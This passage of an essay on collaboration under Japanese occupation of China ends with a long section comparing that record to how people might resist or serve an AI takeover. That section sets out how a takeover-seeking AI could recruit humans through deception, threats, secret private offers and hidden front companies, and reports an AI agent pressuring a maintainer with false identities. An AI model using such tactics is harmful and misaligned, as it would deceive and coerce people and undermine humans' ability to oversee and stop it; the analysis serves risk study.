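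Wang presented his government, which opened in Nanjing in March 1940, as the legitimate Nationalist government returning to its capital. It kept the party's ideology and most of its pre-war policies. It attracted Nationalists whom Chiang had sidelined, and its promise of a constitution won over leaders of small parties that had suffered under his dictatorship. Brook found little evidence that more than a few Chinese collaborators took Japan's war aims seriously, so collaborationism in Hoffmann's sense was rare. Most of those who supported Japan's claims wanted to get rid of Chiang.

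Japan waited eight months before recognising Wang's government because it was still exploring a peace settlement with Chiang. The treaty of November 1940 then let Japan keep troops in north China and Inner Mongolia and gave it a privileged share of the resources there. The north remained under a separate council that largely ignored Wang's government in Nanjing.

As in Burma, Japan offered Wang the most in 1943, when it was losing the war and was least able to keep its promises. In January he declared war on Britain and the United States, and Japan returned its concessions in Chinese ports and gave up its citizens' immunity from Chinese law. His government took over the foreign settlements in Shanghai that summer. In October Japan promised to withdraw all its troops after the war. Wang died in a Japanese hospital in November 1944.

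### Why generals changed sides

Estimates of the forces under Wang and the northern council range from 300,000 to 683,000, partly because they differ on who counts as a soldier. Around 1940 the northern council had 41,000 regular troops, about 135,000 policemen and some 200,000 militiamen, so about one in nine of its armed men belonged to its army. Some histories repeat that more than 1.4 million Chinese collaborationist troops surrendered in 1945, but that total probably includes police and militia.

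Wang could rely on few of these men. The units he trusted most were three guards divisions in Nanjing, one army on the lower Yangzi and a tax police force, which together had between 50,000 and 70,000 men. Many of the others in practice answered to their own commanders rather than to Wang. Chinese soldiers of the time often owed their pay and loyalty to one general, whose importance depended on having troops.

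By 1943, a Nationalist general holding out behind Japanese lines might have gone months without supplies from Chongqing while the Communists recruited in his villages. If he fought the Japanese, he could lose the army that made him valuable, whereas joining Wang's side let him keep his men and weapons, tax a district, and change sides again later. Chiang had reason to forgive him because he expected to fight the Communists after the war. Chiang reportedly even told some commanders to defect so that their units would survive.

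Pang Bingxun and Sun Dianying defected to the Japanese side in May 1943 with part of a Nationalist army group in the Taihang Mountains. Sun was already notorious for looting the tomb of the Empress Dowager Cixi. That summer their troops attacked Communist areas with Japanese support, and the Communists claimed to have destroyed more than 12,000 of these troops. Yet the two men also helped rescue American airmen, and Sun sheltered an American sabotage team at his base. They returned to the Nationalist side in 1945.

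The Communists also had contacts with the enemy. In 1943 their intelligence officer Pan Hannian met Wang Jingwei in Nanjing. When the meeting became known in 1955, the party imprisoned Pan.

The Japanese distrusted the Chinese troops of the collaboration governments, so they gave them few heavy weapons and little ammunition. This left the troops weak, and Japan still needed its own soldiers for serious fighting. It used the Chinese troops mostly to guard railways and towns and to hunt Communist guerrillas.

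### Compared with occupied Europe

Japan had roughly a million soldiers in China south of the Great Wall, where the provinces it claimed to control held some 200 million people. In much of the countryside, the soldiers appeared only on raids. A village head in north China might owe grain to the Japanese, the Nationalists and the Communists in the same season, whereas a Danish official in 1941 served under one unchallenged occupier.

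Greece and Yugoslavia also had rival resistance movements, but in China each rival governed large territories, collected taxes and had a regular army. Brook contrasts China with France, where the struggle over Vichy was partly a French civil war between left and right. He argues that the war with Japan was only to a small degree a war among Chinese, since neither the Nationalists nor the Communists capitulated. His argument fits the delta in 1938 better than the Taihang Mountains in 1943, where Chinese troops serving Japan were fighting Chinese Communists, probably with Chiang's approval.

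The Chinese state was also less settled than the French or Dutch state. People in many counties had lived under several warlords since 1911, and Manchuria had accepted the Nationalist government only at the end of 1928. Robert McClure, a Canadian medical missionary in Henan, wrote in 1938 that the peasants he knew were "used to being conquered". Japanese survey teams reached the same conclusion, which suited Japan because it implied that people would accept Japanese rule as readily as any other. Brook thinks this view is not quite true, because many peasants kept the resistance going. Still, Chinese resistance writers worried about townspeople who saw the invasion as just another change of regime.

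### The hanjian trials

Officials of the Qing dynasty, whose rulers were Manchus, mostly used the word *hanjian* for Han Chinese who rebelled against them. In 1903 the revolutionary Zhang Shizhao argued that the real *hanjian* were Han who served foreigners, including those who had served the Manchus. The war with Japan spread his definition. Zhang later became a lawyer and defended some of the people accused of being *hanjian*.

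The hunt for traitors began before the full-scale war. In 1932 a Shanghai group sent the local coal merchants' association a hand grenade because one member had bought Japanese coal. The merchants drew up "A Pledge of Voluntary Promotion of National Products". On 23 August 1937 Chiang's government made it a crime to be a *hanjian*, or traitor, and soldiers, policemen and secret agents could shoot suspects on the spot. According to a study by Hao, one of Chiang's secret services assassinated at least 930 people as *hanjian* between 1938 and 1945, or about one every three days. Fu Xiao'an, the mayor of Japanese-occupied Shanghai, was killed by his cook.

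After the war the leaders faced trial. Chen Gongbo, who had succeeded Wang, said that his government had preserved the nation's strength and had passively helped Chongqing's resistance, much as Pétain claimed to have shielded the French. Chu Minyi, the government's former foreign minister, spoke of "peaceful resistance". The judges requested more than fifty volumes of documents on Chen's administration and rejected all such arguments, calling the government merely a tool of Japan. Xia considers the verdicts a foregone conclusion. Firing squads shot both men in 1946.

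A government report of July 1947 counted 26,970 people charged, 342 executed and 847 sentenced to life in prison, according to Taipei Times (2019). About one person in 7,400 in the occupied provinces was charged, whereas Dutch prosecutors brought one in 135 people before a tribunal. The Nationalists never controlled much of the occupied countryside, and they had taken most of the collaborationist troops into their own army. Wang's finance minister, Zhou Fohai, had been in secret contact with Chiang's spy chief during the war, and the Nationalists then used him to keep order in Shanghai for a few weeks. A court later sentenced him to death, but Chiang commuted the sentence to life imprisonment.

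The law assumed that the accused were Chinese, but in the port of Xiamen, 96 of the 195 suspects were Taiwanese, who had been Japanese subjects until 1945. One defendant in Shanghai, Zhang Zongyuan, kept changing his mind about whether he was Chinese or Japanese. Investigators decided that he had two native places and that this made his crimes worse, and he too was executed.

The Nationalist government asked ordinary people to report traitors, and many did so to settle private scores. These accusations overwhelmed the courts. The state took the property of the convicted, so the people who had suffered most in the war gained little from the trials. Xia argues that the campaign exposed the Nationalists' corruption and weakened their claim to rule while they were competing with the Communists for China.

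The Communists held mass trials in the areas they took over. In Shandong, petitions signed by the heads of families called for the "disbandment of the puppet armies and strict punishment of traitors", according to Frog in Well's *The Eight Great Disorders and the Oppose Treason Campaign* (2012). Xia thinks such meetings left less room for private grudges than the Nationalists' system did, but that is hard to believe when the accusers in a village had known the accused all their lives. The Communists offered reduced punishment to collaborators who confessed. They also shared out what they confiscated, which gave poorer villagers a reason to want the Communists to stay.

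## What the record implies for resistance to an AI takeover

Some writers on AI risk think that AI systems may one day try to take power from humanity. Their success would depend partly on how people responded. Some expect people to unite against a hostile AI, while others expect many to serve it, as people in occupied countries served the Germans and the Japanese. No AI has ever ruled a country, so both sides have to argue from human history.

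There is a serious case that people would unite against an AI takeover. Civil wars divide people because some would gain from a rebel victory, but an AI takeover would be bad for virtually everyone, so people who saw it coming would have good reason to fight it together. Revolutions show that a quiet population can start fighting very quickly once people expect others to join in. Early AIs would also depend on people for electricity and hardware, and rival AIs might expose one another's plots to win human trust. However, one person who argued in an online debate that people would unite conceded that humanity has a poor record of coordinating on global problems.

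The Soviet prisoners of war who served Germany suggest another weakness in relying on a shared threat to produce resistance. Germany threatened almost all Soviet citizens, so they shared an interest in its defeat. But a starving prisoner who refused a recruiter's bread would probably have died without affecting the war, so that shared interest gave him little reason to refuse.

### Three conquests as precedents

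The case for division draws heavily on the Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early sixteenth century. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) argues that a small force with a modest advantage can sometimes conquer large parts of the world quickly. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro began his conquest of the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, but by 1513 he had taken strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, sometimes from enemies with more cannon.

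Kokotajlo doubts that better weapons alone explain these victories. He thinks that if Cortés had given 500 local warriors his equipment, trained them and left, they would probably not have taken over Mexico. He guesses that the conquistadors also had more experience of conquest, which made them better at strategy and diplomacy. All three won local allies, even while fighting other Europeans. Cortés, for example, had to defeat a Spanish force that had come to arrest him.

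Kokotajlo suggests imagining an AI takeover as a war between people with AI advisers and people without them. The side with advisers wins, but by then the advisers are the real rulers and use the people who obey them to put down those who don't. Other writers on AI risk have suggested that an AI could recruit people through deception, threats or a sincere promise of better treatment after its victory. Its recruits could rent servers and buy property in their own names, which the authorities would find hard to detect. An AI that faced competition from other AIs might need such help most, because if it waited until it could win alone, a rival with human support might strike first.

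The precedents have some problems. Kokotajlo, who says he is not a historian, started with two famous successes and looked for a third. He denies cherry-picking, on the grounds that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. But the Spaniards did not manage to found a colony in Yucatán until the early 1540s, and Cortés's later expeditions to Honduras and California went badly. Epidemics also struck both the Aztecs and the Incas. After readers pointed this out, Kokotajlo limited his claim to times of chaos, then withdrew the limit after reading three long histories. Albuquerque succeeded without an epidemic, but he only wanted ports and did not try to rule a whole empire.

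### The Tlaxcalans and Cortés

The Aztecs had never ruled Tlaxcala, Cortés's most important ally, though Kokotajlo describes it as a city that was thinking about rebelling against them. The archaeologist David Carballo explains in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that the Tlaxcalans had resisted incorporation into the empire for decades.

The Tlaxcalans fought Cortés before they joined him. When he entered their territory in September 1519, he first fought the Otomi, allies of Tlaxcala who lived on its northern frontier, and then the larger Tlaxcalan forces. Once allied with him, the Tlaxcalans gave him tens of thousands of experienced warriors, knowledge of the country, food, and a refuge after the Aztecs drove his men out of Tenochtitlan in 1520.

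According to Spanish chroniclers, the Aztecs then offered Tlaxcala peace and an alliance against the Spaniards. A Tlaxcalan commander, Xicotencatl the Younger, wanted to accept, but other leaders overruled him, and Cortés had him hanged the following year. A united front against the invader would have required the Tlaxcalans to trust an enemy that had threatened them for decades.

Historians now give such allies much of the credit that earlier accounts gave to Cortés. Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, rejects the idea that a few Spaniards brought down great empires with stunning speed. He and Michel Oudijk, in a chapter of Matthew and Oudijk's *Indian Conquistadors* (2007), count about 500 Spaniards and at least 24,000 local allies at the siege of Tenochtitlan. Kokotajlo gives about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 allies. On either count, local people made up at least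 about 98 percent of the army.

The allies may also have made some of the most important decisions. Restall's 2018 book *When Montezuma Met Cortés* argues that the Tlaxcalans chose the Spaniards' route to the capital, according to Cañizares-Esguerra's review of the same title. The route included a detour to Cholula, a city that had recently left its alliance with Tlaxcala and joined the Aztecs. In this account, the Tlaxcalans also planned the massacre of Cholula's lords that followed. The book treats the final siege as a war among the Nahua, the people who spoke the Aztecs' language, in which noble families from the city of Texcoco switched to Tlaxcala's side.

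Some allies conquered territory on their own. In 1584 a nobleman from Tepexi, in what is now Puebla state, asked to be exempt from tribute because of his grandfather's conquests. According to his petition, which Matthew and Oudijk's book describes, Cortés gave the grandfather a lance, a sword and the title of captain, and the grandfather conquered as many as twenty towns before Tenochtitlan fell. About thirty witnesses supported the story. Even if the family exaggerated, local commanders seem to have been more capable than Kokotajlo assumes when he imagines them with Spanish weapons.

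These findings weaken the claim that Spanish cunning explains the conquest, but they support the broader argument that a small outside force can win by joining other people's quarrels. Although the Spaniards depended on their allies, they started the war and benefited most from it in the end.

The Tlaxcalans probably didn't expect Spain to seek direct rule, because a victorious city in central Mexico usually demanded tribute and left its subjects' politics and religion alone. Kokotajlo writes that the Spaniards betrayed their allies and broke their treaties, but Oxford University Press notes that Tlaxcala spent the rest of the century as a semi-autonomous "Indian Republic" within the Spanish empire. To help keep that status, the Tlaxcalans presented the Spanish king with an illustrated history that showed them giving Cortés turkeys at their first meeting and left out their battles against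 him.

A government that used an AI against a rival country could make the same kind of mistake as the Tlaxcalans. It might understand its rival well but judge the AI by its experience of human allies.

### A model of a divided movement

Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, use game theory to study when people unite against a common threat. Their subject is narrower than an AI takeover. In their main example, a movement that wants to stop AI from replacing workers faces a movement that wants to use AI without restrictions.

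The first movement has *m* parts and its opponents have *n*. The opponents have *s* times its total strength, and each side divides its strength equally among its parts. The parts fight a series of battles, and the first movement wins each one with probability

*p* = 1/(1 + *sm*/*n*).

The movement wins the conflict once it has won *n* more battles than it has lost, and it loses once it has lost *m* more than it has won. Splitting up makes each part weaker but lets the movement survive more defeats.

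The table applies their formula to opponents who have ten parts.

| Opponents' total strength | Chance of winning with one part | Two parts | Three parts | Four parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (*s* = 1) | 90% | 96% | 97% | 97% |
| Twice as strong (*s* = 2) | 80% | 84% | 79% | 62% |
| Four times as strong (*s* = 4) | 60% | 39% | 8% | 1% |

Park and Tegmark prove that complete unity is always best for a resistance movement facing a strong enough opponent. Some division helps slightly against an equal opponent, but splitting into four parts makes defeat almost certain against one four times as strong. The opponents' unity matters too. If they were four times as strong and also fought as one, even a united movement would have only a 20 percent chance of winning.

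Uniting requires each member of a movement to give something up immediately, while the benefits of victory come later. Suppose two halves of a movement could raise their chance of winning from 39 to 60 percent by uniting against an opponent four times as strong. A member who discounts the future at 5 percent a year should agree to unite if he would lose less than about four times the yearly benefit of winning. At 50 percent a year, he should agree only if he would lose less than a third of the yearly benefit.

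Members may also refuse to unite because they underestimate the harm they face or are sure they will win anyway. A defeatist refuses because he is sure the group will lose, much as some South Vietnamese peasants stopped resisting the Vietcong once they thought a Communist victory nearly certain. If he believes the opponent is forty times as strong, he will put the benefit of uniting at less than one in a million.

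Park and Tegmark call a member "collaborationist" if he expects to gain from the other side's victory, whatever his ideology. Such a person would refuse to unite even if doing so required no sacrifice. Their example is the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who said in a talk in Shanghai that people should not fear or resist "succession" by AI. Sutton also fits Hoffmann's narrower definition, since he thinks greater minds should not have to serve people. But a talk about the distant future is weak evidence that he or anyone else would help an AI attacking people now.

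The paper's evidence is mostly illustrative. Park and Tegmark describe digital artists in 2022 who could not decide whether to oppose image generators, and who saw the generators improve greatly within a year. They also describe Hollywood writers who united and won protections against AI after a 146-day strike. Neither case involved an AI trying to seize power.

The model exaggerates the power of one reluctant member, because it requires everyone to agree before the parts can unite. But it understates the harm a collaborator can do. As in Che, Huang and Lim's model, a member can refuse to unite but can't join the enemy. The Tlaxcalans did far more harm to the Aztecs by fighting beside Cortés than they could have done by staying at home.

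### Where an AI would differ from an occupier

Germany offered French firms contracts because it needed what they made. An AI that still needed people to run power stations and make computer chips would also have a reason to offer good terms. Once machines could do this work, it would have less reason to bargain. People who had helped it might then be in the position of the workers in the Łódź ghetto, whose usefulness protected them only for a while. An AI would therefore need human help most at an early stage, when people could still stop it by refusing.

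At that stage, the AI might also struggle to find help. If Kalyvas is right that people mainly help whichever side controls the place where they live, an AI that controlled nothing would attract few helpers except those it could pay, deceive or persuade. Its position would improve if people had already put it in charge of payments, medical records or police cameras. Russia's passport rules in occupied Ukraine show how much pressure an authority can apply by controlling access to pensions and medicine, and an AI with access to such systems might be able to apply similar pressure without a garrison.

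An AI would have no ethnic kin to recruit, whereas Germany recruited ethnic Germans from other countries into the Waffen-SS. Some people might side with an AI because they had become attached to it as a companion, but nobody knows how many would.

However, an AI could deal with each person separately. The Germans had too few policemen in France to do this, so they had to work through officials and informers, whose neighbours might notice them. An AI running millions of copies of itself could make everyone a private offer, and neighbours would not see who had accepted. It could also tell each person that the others had already given in. Many French legislators at Vichy seem to have decided how to vote by guessing what their colleagues would do, and private messages could make such guesses much easier to manipulate.

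Some people might help an AI without knowing it. Suppose a man leases a warehouse to a company that an AI secretly controls. He is helping the AI just as a baker who sells bread to a garrison helps the occupiers, but the baker knows who his customers are. The warehouse owner has no reason to consider who will win, whether anyone will punish him or where his loyalties lie. Most explanations of why people collaborate would therefore not apply to him, and a call for human unity would not change his behaviour unless somebody told him who his tenant was. The same could be true of soldiers in Kokotajlo's war between advised and unadvised people, who might believe they were just defending their country.

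If people believed that an AI meant to kill everyone, they would have much less reason to serve it. The lesser-evil argument would also be much weaker if nobody would be safe afterwards. But the Germans hid their plans from the Jews they deported, and an AI could hide its plans too. It could also promise to spare its helpers, as the Germans temporarily exempted the Amsterdam council's staff from deportation. People elsewhere might stand aside if the first attack seemed to threaten only one country, as the bystander can in Che, Huang and Lim's model.

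Perhaps the most important difference between German occupation and an AI takeover is that people under German occupation could hope for rescue by the Allies, and those who served Germany had reason to fear punishment if it lost. If an AI had defeated every government, nobody would be left to rescue people or punish collaborators, so people might give up sooner. Until then, governments could still threaten to punish collaborators and offer pardons to those who came back, as the Soviet Union did for the men of Vladimir Gil's brigade.

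### Persuasion and refusal in 2026

An AI without territory might have to rely on persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. This is good evidence that AI can influence what people do as well as what they say. But giving money in a study is very different from betraying a neighbour or handing over a power station, and the donors had no reason to think they were helping an enemy.

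The institute has also reported a case in which an AI agent used false identities to pressure a software maintainer, the person who decides which changes go into a program, but he refused. The case shows that someone in a useful position can resist this kind of pressure, though one refusal is not enough to estimate how often others would give in. The agent also lacked the power over his wages, home or family that occupiers have usually used to make unwilling people cooperate.
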